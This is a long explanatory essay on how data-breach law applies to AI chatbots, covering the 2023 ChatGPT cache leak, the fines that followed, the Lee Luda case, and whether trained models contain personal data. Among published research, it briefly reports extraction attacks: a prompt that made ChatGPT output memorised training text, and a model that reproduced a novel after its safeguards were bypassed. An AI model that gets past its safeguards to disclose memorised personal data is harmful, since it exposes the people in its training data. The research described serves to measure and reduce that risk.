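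Regulators don't require a broken safeguard to find a breach either. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published guidelines with worked examples in 2021. In one, a shop mixes up two orders of shoes, so each customer receives the other's packing slip. The Board treats this as a breach that the shop needs only to record internally. In another, an impostor who knows a customer's tax number and postal address gets a telecoms call centre to change the email address for the customer's bills. The Board expects the company to tell both the regulator and the customer.

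LfD Niedersachsen, the regulator for the German state of Lower Saxony, often deals with such mistakes. Its *26. Tätigkeitsbericht 2020* describes letters sent to the wrong person and newsletters that showed every recipient's address, the same mistake Lilly made. The regulator ranks the newsletter error high among recurring errors. It advised organisations to train staff regularly and suggested email software that warns of the error or prevents it.

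Some wrongful disclosures aren't breaches of security. Suppose the rental company decided that its assistant should tell each customer who had last driven the car. The company would probably have no legal ground for this, and a regulator could act against it. But the data would be going where the company intended, so the problem would be the decision to disclose it. If the model invented an address for a customer, the issue would be accuracy. It's much less clear how to classify a reply that repeats a stranger's phone number from the training data, partly because regulators and developers disagree about whether a trained model contains personal data.

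The best test is probably whether the company meant to keep the data from the person who received it. This gives a clear answer in the rental example, but not in every case. In July 2026, conversations that people had shared from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, turned up in web searches. *Claude-samtaler ble søkbare for alle* (Mehammer, 2026) reports that Norway's regulator thought Anthropic should have foreseen the risk. Norway isn't in the EU, but it also applies the GDPR. Under Article 32, failing to foresee a risk can count against a company even if the result doesn't meet the definition of a breach.

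### The car-rental example under the GDPR

The rental company would probably have violated Article 32 in both variants. 1&1 lost even though it asked callers for two facts, and the assistant released a booking without confirming that the customer was the person named in it. Like 1&1, the rental company also had a cheap fix available.

Both variants are breaches too, because any personal data counts. The remaining duties depend on risk. For a single reply to an honest customer who agrees to delete it, they probably work out like this:

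| Duty | Variant A (name, address, rental dates) | Variant B (also a licence number) |
|---|---|---|
| Record the breach internally | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the regulator | Probably not | Probably |
| Tell the other customer | Only if there is a particular danger | Uncertain |

Variant A resembles the mixed-up shoe orders, so the company might not have to report it to the regulator. Variant B is harder to judge because a licence number can be used for identity fraud, but an honest stranger is unlikely to commit it. The answers would change if the company searched its logs and found that the same lookup had exposed the data of 500 other customers.

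European law covers more disclosures than California's, but it doesn't always require the company to tell the person concerned. In variant B, the company must write to the other customer if California's statute applies, however small the risk. Under the GDPR, it might report the disclosure to the regulator and never inform the customer.

The company can also easily misjudge the risk, because a booking doesn't show whether the customer is hiding from someone. It should at least ask whether the two customers know each other. People with the same name in the same area may well be relatives, and the caller in the 1&1 case knew the customer.

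### Staff who paste personal data into chatbots

Staff can also disclose personal data by entering it into another company's chatbot. Denmark's regulator received at least 77 breach reports of this kind from Danish organisations between the start of 2024 and October 2026, 49 of them in 2026, according to B.T.'s *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger med AI* (2026). The data included names, national identity numbers and health information. In one case, an employee of an after-school club gave ChatGPT photos of the children to make "funny football pictures" for the World Cup.

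The broadcaster TV 2 obtained these figures by requesting access to the regulator's files. They are counts of reports, so the increase could mean that more staff are pasting in data, that more employers are noticing, or both. Employees who break a rule also have a reason to keep quiet about it.

*Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026), which the regulator Datatilsynet published on December 1, describes the cases. Some staff had used tools that their employer didn't allow. Others had broken their employer's rules by putting personal data into permitted tools. Most of the organisations had written guidelines and had tried to make staff aware of them. Datatilsynet concluded that such measures are often not enough by themselves. It will now also look for technical measures, at least where an organisation handles a lot of personal data, and for checks that the measures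 work, such as logging staff use of AI and spot checks.

Datatilsynet took the same view of Kerteminde municipality, which it began investigating in June 2026 after press coverage. Kerteminde had limited general AI access on its computers to one tool and had instructed staff in its guidelines not to use that tool for casework or personal data. Datatilsynet stressed that the municipality needed appropriate measures, possibly including technical ones, because instructions and bans generally don't deal with the risk. It then closed the case without further action.

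These cases fit even a narrow reading of "breach of security", since the employee broke a rule meant to protect the data. They also suggest that a deployer whose only safeguard is an instruction in the prompt would have trouble persuading a regulator that it's enough, because written rules may not be enough even for employees, who can be disciplined. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, models often failed to decline requests for confidential data even with such an instruction.

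### The proposal to report fewer breaches

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, a company would have to notify the regulator of a breach only if it is likely to result in a high risk, which is already the GDPR's threshold for telling the people affected. The deadline for notifying the regulator would increase from 72 hours to 96. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can amend the proposal, and both must adopt it before it becomes law.

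Under that threshold, variant A would almost never reach a regulator, and a single variant B reply probably wouldn't either. Article 32 would still require the company to secure its bookings, but unless someone complained, a regulator would have little reason to examine how the assistant looks them up.

The argument for the change is that small mistakes take up time that companies and regulators could spend on serious ones. A report about two pairs of shoes, for example, does little to make anyone safer. The Danish reports are a good argument against the change. Some of them might fall below the higher threshold, since one employee pasting a few names into a chatbot doesn't look like a high risk, but Datatilsynet learned from the reports together that written rules weren't working. If a lookup tool gave out one wrong booking at a time, the evidence would likewise be spread across reports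 that each look too minor to send.

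## ChatGPT's leak of March 2023

On March 20, 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The leak came from the ordinary software around the model, not from the model's output. Regulators in Italy and South Korea fined OpenAI for not reporting the leak to them as the law required, though a court in Rome later annulled the Italian fine. Neither regulator found that OpenAI's security had been inadequate.

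### How the service mixed up its users

Many websites keep copies of frequently used data in a cache, a fast temporary store, so that they don't have to query the main database for every request. ChatGPT cached user information with a program called Redis. OpenAI explains in *March 20 ChatGPT outage* that its server connected to Redis through an open-source library, redis-py, which kept a pool of connections open and reused them.

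Each connection worked like a pair of queues. The server put requests into one queue and took answers from the other. Suppose Anna and Ben both subscribe to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. The fault could then play out like this:

1. The server asks the cache for Anna's account details.
2. Something cancels the request after the server has sent it but before the server has collected the answer.
3. The connection goes back into the pool with Anna's details still waiting in it.
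4. The server uses the same connection to ask for Ben's details, takes the next answer in the queue and gets Anna's.
5. Ben opens his subscription page and sees Anna's name and address.

The leftover answer was usually the wrong type of data for the new request, so the user got an error. If the type matched, the answer looked valid. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI made a server change that unintentionally caused a spike in cancelled requests, which made mix-ups more likely.

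For the next nine hours, a subscriber could see another subscriber's name, email address and payment address, along with their card's type, expiry date and last four digits. OpenAI said this may have affected 1.2% of the subscribers who were active in that period. It believed the number whose data actually reached someone else was "extremely low", because the recipient had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the subscription page at the wrong moment. It also said a few mix-ups might have happened before March 20, but it hadn't confirmed any.

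A user reported the problem at 7:50 a.m., according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali. Unlike OpenAI, the Garante attributes the fault to errors in how OpenAI's systems distributed traffic, which sent some prompts and replies to the wrong users' queues. It also says that chats were visible together with their owners' registration details, which would be more serious than exposing a list of chat titles. But later in the decision the Garante calls the cause a bug in an open-source library, and South Korea's regulator also traced the leak to the cache, so OpenAI's account of the cause is probably more accurate.

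OpenAI fixed the bug and added a check that data from the cache matches the user who asked for it. This check works outside the model, like the street check in the simulation by Zhao and colleagues. A service with separate accounts always has to keep them apart, so it's fair to ask why OpenAI didn't already have this check.

### Italy's ban and fine

The Garante learned of the leak from the press. On March 30, 2023, it issued an emergency order that temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On April 11 it agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. These included clearer privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, an age check and a public information campaign. None of the conditions concerned security, even though the leak had started the investigation.

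In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of its 2023 turnover. Only €320,000 of this was for the leak, which OpenAI hadn't reported. The Garante imposed €9 million for failings over the legal basis for training, privacy notices and age checks, and €5.68 million, almost 18 times the amount for the leak, because OpenAI hadn't run the information campaign as ordered.

The €320,000 was for violating Article 33, which requires a company to notify the regulator of a breach. OpenAI had notified the Irish regulator within 72 hours, but not the Garante. It told the Garante that it was about to set up an Irish subsidiary and had assumed in good faith that the Irish regulator would pass the report on. The report listed the number of affected users in each country, including 440 in Italy.

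The Garante rejected this explanation. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator, while a company with no EU base has to deal with the regulator of every member state where it operates. By its own account, OpenAI had no Irish company on March 23, so the Garante said it should have notified the regulator of every European country whose residents were affected. A company with customers across the EU but no base there could have to file more than two dozen reports within 72 hours.

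The Garante rated the violation as minor because it involved few Italians and ordinary kinds of data, and because OpenAI had acted quickly and told another regulator. In the published parts of its defence, OpenAI didn't dispute that the incident was a breach.

In its original charges, the Garante treated OpenAI's email to affected users as an admission that the leak put them at high risk, because the GDPR requires such notice only when the risk is high. OpenAI replied that it had considered the risk low and told users voluntarily. The Garante didn't repeat the argument when it explained its finding. If regulators adopted this argument, companies would have a reason not to notify users unless the law required it.

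### What the Rome court decided

OpenAI challenged the fine on ten grounds. On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) accepted the first, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case. It annulled the whole decision without ruling on the other nine grounds, one of which concerned Article 33.

The dispute over jurisdiction was about timing. OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, four days after the leak. The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024. On February 15, 2024, Ireland's regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's base in the EU. The Garante referred the ongoing violations to Ireland's regulator but kept those it considered complete, including the failure to report the leak.

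The court held that the Garante should have handed over everything. It relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, under which a case moves to the regulator of a company's new home country if the company establishes itself in the EU during an investigation, unless another regulator has already made a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the Board had described the problem as mainly one of continuing violations. The court answered that "mainly" doesn't mean "only", and that under the Garante's approach a judge would have to examine the merits of each violation just to determine who could investigate it. Other national regulators had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

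The judgment therefore doesn't establish whether OpenAI broke Article 33. OpenAI contested the charge, and the court didn't rule on it. The Garante's position still looks fairly strong, because the court accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024. That suggests Italy was also competent in March 2023, when OpenAI reported only to Ireland.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects Ireland's Data Protection Commission to take up the alleged violations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). The Commission doesn't appear to have announced an inquiry into OpenAI over the leak. It spent part of 2025 regulating how large technology firms based in Ireland train generative AI models, according to the *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). It also investigates chatbots, and in February 2026 it opened a formal inquiry into X over sexualised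 images that X's chatbot Grok made of real people. In Italy, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali has "temporarily removed" its decision from its website.

The court's rule matters most for short incidents. The leak lasted nine hours, but the Garante took more than 19 months to impose a fine, which gave OpenAI plenty of time to get its Irish base recognised.

### South Korea: a late report but adequate security

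South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) also investigated the leak on its own initiative, after OpenAI's public notice and press reports. It found that it had affected 687 users in South Korea. In July 2023 the PIPC fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, for not reporting the leak within 24 hours of learning about it, as The Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak* reported.

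The PIPC also examined OpenAI's security, which the Garante hardly discussed in its reasons. After meeting with technical experts, the PIPC concluded that OpenAI hadn't neglected the protective measures generally expected of a company, partly because the bug had been unknown. It didn't penalize OpenAI over its security, but recommended that the company inspect its own systems and take steps to prevent another leak.

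In the PIPC's view, OpenAI had met its duty to secure the data but not its duty to report the leak. A rental company whose assistant disclosed a booking through an unknown fault in a vendor's software could be in the same position. It would find it harder to defend its security as reasonable if researchers had already described the fault, as with a lookup tool that returns the first of two customers with the same name.

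South Korea's 24-hour limit for reporting a leak gave companies very little time. OpenAI found only after "deeper investigation" that the bug had exposed payment details as well as chat titles, and it told affected users four days after the leak. South Korea has since extended the limit to 72 hours, but the PIPC still applies the old limit to older incidents. In one of them, search engines could access the administrator page of a website run for SK Telecom for about six weeks, which exposed the names and mobile numbers of 1,140 people. The PIPC treated this as a leak that SK Telecom should have reported.

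The PIPC's case against Kakao, which runs the messaging app KakaoTalk, turned out very differently. In 2023 the press reported that criminals were selling data about people who used the app's Open Chat rooms. According to CPO Magazine, hackers had exploited user ID numbers that Kakao hadn't encrypted. The PIPC fined Kakao 15.1 billion won for poor security. It also fined the company 7.8 million won for failing to notify, according to Kaamel's *South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) Fines Kakao*.

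Kakao sued and lost in January 2026. The Seoul Administrative Court held that the database on sale, which linked phone numbers to profile names and chat rooms, was a leak of personal information, and that Kakao had broken the law by not telling the authorities or its users. The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Loses Lawsuit Challenging Fine for 'Personal Information Leak'* reports that the court also upheld the security fine. Kakao had begun encrypting new chat rooms in August 2020 but not existing ones. The court said Kakao therefore knew, or should have known, about the danger.

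Kakao knew of its weakness and fixed only part of it, whereas OpenAI's bug was new to everyone. That difference mattered far more to the total penalty than the failure to notify, since Kakao's security fine was more than 1,900 times its notification fine. When notification fines are that small, a company has little financial reason to report a leak it thinks nobody else will discover, particularly if the report could lead the regulator to examine its security.

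### The FTC's questions

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena but comes before any lawsuit. Such investigations are normally confidential. This one became public on July 13, 2023, when The Washington Post published a leaked, redacted copy of the demand, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*.

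The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive privacy and data security practices, or had put consumers at risk of harm, "including reputational harm" (Mintz, 2023). It asked for information about the March leak and any other "incident, outage, bug, or other data security vulnerability" (SiliconANGLE, 2023) that might have affected OpenAI's models. It also asked about prompt injection and, according to Alston & Bird, the risks of plugins, which connect ChatGPT to outside services.

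These questions were broader than the Korean case because they covered attacks on the model as well as a fault in the service. A senator opposed them in a September 2023 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), objecting that the FTC meant to police AI "despite receiving no explicit statutory authorization".

The FTC doesn't appear to have announced a complaint, a settlement or a decision to close the inquiry. It may still have found something wrong, but other companies can learn little from the lack of an announcement.

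If the FTC had brought a case over the leak, Eli Lilly's mistaken email would have been the obvious precedent, since neither disclosure resulted from an attack. The FTC could have asked whether OpenAI tested the server change that triggered the mix-ups. OpenAI could have replied that no expert had warned about this fault, unlike the one exploited in the attack on Guess.

### Why the leak was easy to classify

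The March leak was easy to call a breach for several reasons. The data came from stored records that each belonged to one account. OpenAI meant to keep the accounts separate, so nobody could argue that the software had worked as intended. OpenAI could also use its logs to work out who might be affected, contact them and say when the leak had ended.

Almost half of the 6,521 data breaches that Ireland's regulator handled in 2025 involved data sent to the wrong recipient, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. The Italian and Korean regulators treated the ChatGPT leak as a breach even though there was no hacker and the recipients were ordinary subscribers. Their decisions weaken any argument that a chatbot disclosure can't be a breach if the recipient did nothing wrong.

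The leak was a harder case under American law. California's notification statute probably didn't require OpenAI to tell subscribers that their payment details had been exposed, because the last four digits of a card aren't a full card number and the other details weren't among the data the statute lists. A conversation title that mentioned someone's illness might have counted as medical information, but only if the stranger who saw the title also saw that person's name.

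The car-rental example has most of the features that made the leak easy to classify, but the rental company's lookup tool worked as programmed. ChatGPT's cache had plainly malfunctioned, so no regulator had to decide whether a breach of security requires a malfunction.

The leak is a much weaker guide to cases where a model discloses data it has memorised. If ChatGPT repeats a stranger's phone number from its training data, that person may never have used the service, and OpenAI may have no way to contact them. There would also be no bug fix to mark when the exposure ended. The number might be wrong, or belong to someone else with the same name. The Garante objected to ChatGPT's replies because they gave false information about people. It treated this as a violation of the GDPR's accuracy rule, separate from the breach, and left it to Ireland to decide.

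## Lee Luda, and whether a trained model contains personal data

Lee Luda was a South Korean chatbot that Scatter Lab built from people's private messages. It reportedly gave out strangers' names, addresses and bank account numbers in its replies. ChatGPT's leak in March 2023, by contrast, came from the software around the model.

South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, fined Scatter Lab in 2021, and a Seoul court awarded damages in 2025. Both decisions were mainly about the company's use of the messages without proper consent, not about what the chatbot said. Neither settled whether a trained model contains personal data. If it does, stealing the model could be a breach even if the model never discloses that data in a conversation.

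### How Lee Luda chose its replies

Scatter Lab ran an app called Science of Love. Users gave it their chats from the messaging app KakaoTalk and paid for an estimate of how much the other person liked them. The company reused these chats, and others from another app, Text At, to build Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Lee Luda launched on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020 and attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021 after complaints about its offensive remarks on sexual minorities.

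Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* describes two uses of the chats. The company trained Lee Luda's model on about 9.4 billion sentences from about 600,000 users, without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. It also put about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties into a response database. To answer a user, Lee Luda picked one of those sentences and sent it.

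Lee Luda replied with messages that real women had typed to someone else, rather than generating text token by token as ChatGPT does. If a reply contained an address, the address was most likely in a stored message and nobody had removed it.

Users reported seeing real names and detailed addresses, according to Asia Economy's *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues*. Bank account numbers also reportedly appeared with the account holders' names, according to Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* These complaints came in the first weeks of the scandal and don't show how often Luda disclosed personal data.

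Lee Luda's database is closer to the car-rental company's bookings than to memorisation, because the software retrieves stored text from both. But an identity check wouldn't have helped, because none of Lee Luda's users had any right to see a stranger's chats, whereas a customer has a right to see their own booking. Scatter Lab would have had to remove the personal data from the sentences or leave the sentences out of the database.

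### What the regulator punished

The PIPC began investigating in January 2021 and announced its decision on April 28. It found eight violations of South Korea's privacy law and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, about $92,900. According to Jo, the violations included these:

- Scatter Lab used the chats for Lee Luda, which went beyond the purpose for which it had collected them.
- It failed to inform users clearly and get their consent.
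- It collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent.
- It processed information about users' sex lives without separate consent.
- It kept the data of people who had closed their accounts, and didn't delete or separate the data of people who had been inactive for more than a year.
- It published chat sentences that could identify people on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

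The PIPC could have made every one of these findings even if Lee Luda's replies had never included a name or an address.

Scatter Lab argued that its users had consented. The privacy policies of its two apps mentioned "new service development", and the company treated logging in as agreement. The PIPC held that users couldn't have expected those words to cover a chatbot. According to *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021), the PIPC also doubted that users had agreed to a service that could reveal their conversations to other people. The PIPC therefore treated the risk of disclosure as a reason to interpret the consent narrowly.

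The users' chat partners had never logged in. Cho, in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*, lists consent from those partners among the main issues. The same problem arises in Brown and colleagues' example of Alice's divorce, where one person's consent can't cover what another person wrote.

The GitHub violation was the only one that concerned a disclosure. From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab posted AI models there along with 1,431 chat sentences. The sentences included 22 names without surnames, 34 locations, people's gender, and whether they were friends or lovers. The company said internal test samples had ended up in the published code and its automatic filter had missed some identifying details.

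Park's introduction instead links the sharing violation to Lee Luda's response database. But the fuller account later in the same article links it to GitHub, as do Jo and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. The link to GitHub is more likely to be right.

Only one of the violations involved giving data to outsiders, and the PIPC treated it as a failure to pseudonymise the data properly (to remove or replace direct identifiers). Yonhap's description of the penalty as one for "leaking" personal data is therefore misleading. The reported violations don't include inadequate security or failure to report a breach, so the case is weak authority for treating a chatbot's reply as a notifiable breach, even though it's one of the clearest examples of a chatbot reportedly giving out private data.

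Park also objected that it's very hard to find every identifying detail in billions of informal sentences, and that a company can't easily tell how much removal is enough. Park suggested that regulators shouldn't punish a company for missing a detail unless it acted intentionally or with gross negligence. That standard wouldn't have helped Scatter Lab much, since according to the PIPC it had made no attempt to remove names or phone numbers before training.

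### The damages award

Users sued, and the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for them on June 12, 2025. It found that Scatter Lab hadn't obtained clear and meaningful consent, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data well enough and that training a chatbot was "scientific research", which doesn't require consent.

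The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 won (about $73) and 400,000 won. Scatter Lab has appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*).

The regulator's fine comes to about 172 won for each of the 600,000 people. The smallest award is about 580 times that. If all 600,000 could claim it, Scatter Lab would owe 60 billion won, but only those who sue can collect.

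The PIPC has since used a stronger remedy than a fine. In January 2025 it ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model built with the data of 40 million Kakao Pay users, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. This order doesn't settle whether a trained model contains personal data either, because a regulator could justify destroying a model that contained none, to stop the company from keeping what it gained from the unlawful use.

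### What it means for a model to memorise

Anyone with access to Lee Luda's response database could have searched it for an address. A model like the one behind ChatGPT has only its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions, so there is no list of sentences to search.

Most of this adjustment teaches the model general patterns, such as a street name often following a house number. But the model can also improve its predictions by fitting one particular passage. It may then predict a person's actual phone number as the most likely text after their name and the word "phone", which means it has memorised the number.

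Researchers commonly test for memorisation with text they know was in the training data. They take a passage of 100 tokens, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Repeating this with thousands of random passages gives a memorisation rate. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that the rate rises with model size, the number of times a passage occurs in the training data and the length of the prompt. They estimated that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data.

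The weakness of this test is that the researcher starts with half of the document, which a stranger usually doesn't have. Researchers can also prompt a model without any document and search the training data, or a large collection of web text, for its output. This is closer to what an outsider could do, but it gives only a minimum for how much the model has memorised, because the prompts may not bring out every memorised passage.

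Researchers have to rule out guessing. A model may produce the right surname only because that surname is common. A correct ten-digit phone number is much better evidence, because a random guess would be right only once in ten billion attempts.

A related technique, membership inference, tries to find out only whether a particular text was in the training data. That can be sensitive too. If a clinic trained a model on its patients' records, learning that someone's record was among them reveals that the person was a patient.

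### What researchers have extracted

The early evidence came from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) used it to generate 600,000 text samples. They selected 1,800 to which the model seemed to assign unusually high probability and checked them against the training data with OpenAI's help. The model had memorised 604 of them. Of these, 46 named individuals outside news stories and 32 contained contact details, some of which belonged to businesses.

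About 13% of the confirmed passages contained names or contact details. An ordinary user would have come across such details far less often, because the researchers had searched for samples that looked memorised.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found an unusual kind of prompt that made ChatGPT stop answering as an assistant and output training text. ChatGPT had seemed safer at first because OpenAI had trained it to answer as a helpful assistant instead of just continuing a text. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200 in fees. Of the outputs they checked for personal data, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

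That 16.9% was also measured under attack, so it isn't the share of normal conversations in which ChatGPT gave out somebody's number. The experiment did show that the assistant training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. A developer therefore can't show that a model holds no personal data just by showing that it usually doesn't reveal any.

Results from newer models are mixed. Google's technical report on Gemma 3 (2025) found much less memorisation than in the company's earlier models. Google also screened the memorised outputs for personal information and detected none. Google was testing its own models, but it used the known-passage method, which makes it easy for a model to repeat its training text.

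*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results for a famous novel. The researchers recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost 96% after they bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 produced only 4% before it refused to continue.

These results are compatible because the web contains many copies and quotations of Harry Potter, while a private person's phone number may appear on only one page. The people most at risk are probably those whose details others have copied from site to site, such as victims of online harassment. An average rate would not show their higher risk. Developers have also replaced all four commercial models in the book experiment, and a test with a novel can't measure how often a model repeats a private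 person's details.

### Hamburg's answer

Lawyers were considering whether a model could be personal data before ChatGPT existed. *Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) pointed out that attackers could sometimes recover training data from a model or learn whose data it was trained on, and argued that the law might therefore treat some models as personal data. People could then have rights over the model itself, such as the right to have their data erased from it.

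Hamburg's data protection regulator argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens, often fragments of words, and turns the relationships between them into numbers, leaving no record of a person that anyone could look up. On this view, the GDPR applies to the training, to what users type and to what the model produces, but not to the model itself. Someone could object to a reply but couldn't demand that a company correct or erase the parameters.

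The view that a trained model doesn't contain personal data spares a company that merely stores a copy from having to answer requests from millions of strangers. It is also fairly accurate for most of the training data, since most passages leave no trace that anyone can recover.

The argument is much less convincing for passages the model does output. If a model repeatedly gives a person's correct ten-digit number that isn't in the prompt, and the model has no access to outside data, the number must come from the parameters. It is there even though nobody can see it, just as a name is still in a compressed file even though nobody can read it in the raw contents.

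### The European Data Protection Board's test

Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) about this in September 2024, when the national regulators had no common position. The Board replied that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It accepted that some models trained on personal data could be anonymous, but said that regulators must decide case by case.

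It began with models that can't be anonymous because they exist to give out personal data from their training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice. For other models, it said personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. Information can relate to a person however it is encoded, and this includes inaccurate information that the model infers.

A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. A regulator must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology.

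The test is strict because it applies to "any data subject", meaning every person in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on text about 50 million people, and an outsider could extract the details of one in every million. The model isn't anonymous, because the risk to those 50 people isn't tiny, even though the average risk is.

The version of ChatGPT that Nasr and colleagues tested would almost certainly have failed this standard, because their method cost $200 and the results included real contact details. Gemma 3 is harder to judge. Google's result would help, but the EDPB says a successful test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks it covers.

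A regulator might also accept less testing for a model that only a company's staff can use than for one that anyone can download. However, the Board wants developers to consider what would happen if an internal model leaked. A filter on the replies won't stop someone who has the model's files, because they can run it without the filter.

The developer has to document all this, including its choice of sources, its privacy techniques and its test results. If the documents don't support a claim that a model is anonymous, the regulator can find that the developer has failed to demonstrate compliance with the GDPR. Similarly, in the European damages cases, a company has to prove that its security was appropriate.

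The Board's opinion guides regulators but doesn't bind the courts. In September 2025, in a case about pseudonymised comments sent to the consultancy Deloitte, the EU Court of Justice held that the same data can be personal for one holder but not for another who can't identify anyone from it. A developer might use that ruling to argue that a model isn't personal data for a customer who has no realistic way of extracting any from it. The argument would be weaker for a model that anyone can download.

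Copyright lawyers are debating nearly the same question. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it, even though the copy is spread over many parameters. In November 2025 a Munich court accepted much the same reasoning for song lyrics in OpenAI's models. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. Both courts had to consider whether a model's parameters can contain a work that nobody can see in them, though neither decided what counts as personal data.

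The EDPB's position seems better for breach law, provided that regulators apply it only to people whose data the model can disclose. A model can contain one person's phone number without containing anything about the millions of other people in its training data.

### When losing the model is a breach

If an intruder copies only a model from its developer's servers, and the model isn't anonymous, the intruder has personal data and the developer has had a personal data breach. The GDPR requires the developer to record the breach and, depending on the risk, report it.

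Telling the people affected would be much harder than it was for OpenAI in March 2023, because a developer usually has no list of the people whose details its model has memorised. When the risk to them is high, the GDPR allows a public announcement if contacting each person would take disproportionate effort. But an announcement that a stolen model may contain somebody's phone number wouldn't help readers much.

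On Hamburg's view, a developer whose model is stolen has lost a valuable trade secret but no personal data. A breach could occur only when the model discloses personal data in a reply. This avoids pointless announcements, but the intruder can query the stolen model privately for years. The developer will never see the replies, so the people whose data they disclose may never hear about it.

Publishing a model for anyone to download isn't a breach merely because the model contains personal data. If the developer knew the data was there, it disclosed the data intentionally, and the question is whether it had a legal ground for publishing. If it meant to keep phone numbers out and failed, the case looks more like Eli Lilly's email, where the company meant to send the message but not the list of addresses. Publication is also hard to reverse, because the developer can't delete other people's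 copies.

Scatter Lab's GitHub page contained both models and readable chat sentences. According to the published accounts, the PIPC based its finding on the sentences, so it didn't need to decide whether the models held personal data as well.

American law would cover fewer of these cases. Even if a model's parameters count as computerised data in California, the notification duty would apply only if the model held the types of personal data the statute lists. If an intruder took the model but never tried to extract that data, the developer could also argue that nobody had acquired it.

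The rental company can mostly avoid the problem by leaving its bookings in the database. If the assistant looks up a record only when it needs one, someone who steals the model gets no bookings, and the company can erase a customer's data by deleting a row. If the company fine-tunes the model on old bookings instead, the parameters may retain some of them. Stealing the model could then expose customers' data, and deleting the database wouldn't remove what the model had memorised.

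### Reducing memorisation, and what it costs

Deduplication means removing repeated passages from the data before training. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that it made models produce memorised text about ten times less often, without making them worse at predicting text. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that, on average, models generated a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times more often than one that occurred once.

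The developer pays for the computing needed to compare all those documents, but then has less text to train on. The main limit is that deduplication finds repeated wording, not repeated facts. If 30 websites give a person's address in 30 different sentences, all 30 sentences may stay in the training data. A model may also memorise a passage that occurs only once.

Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much any one record can influence the finished model. During training, software calculates how each record would change the parameters, caps the size of that change and adds random noise to the total of these changes. Even a record unlike all the others then has little effect.

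The guarantee compares two models, one trained with a particular record and one trained without it. For any outcome, such as the model giving out a certain phone number:

chance with the record ≤ e^ε × chance without it + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way, with ε of at most 2 and δ of about 1.1 in ten billion. Suppose a model trained without a certain document would guess a person's ten-digit number once in ten billion attempts. Adding the document could multiply that chance by at most e², or about 7.4, and then add δ, which gives a still negligible maximum of about 8.5 in ten billion.

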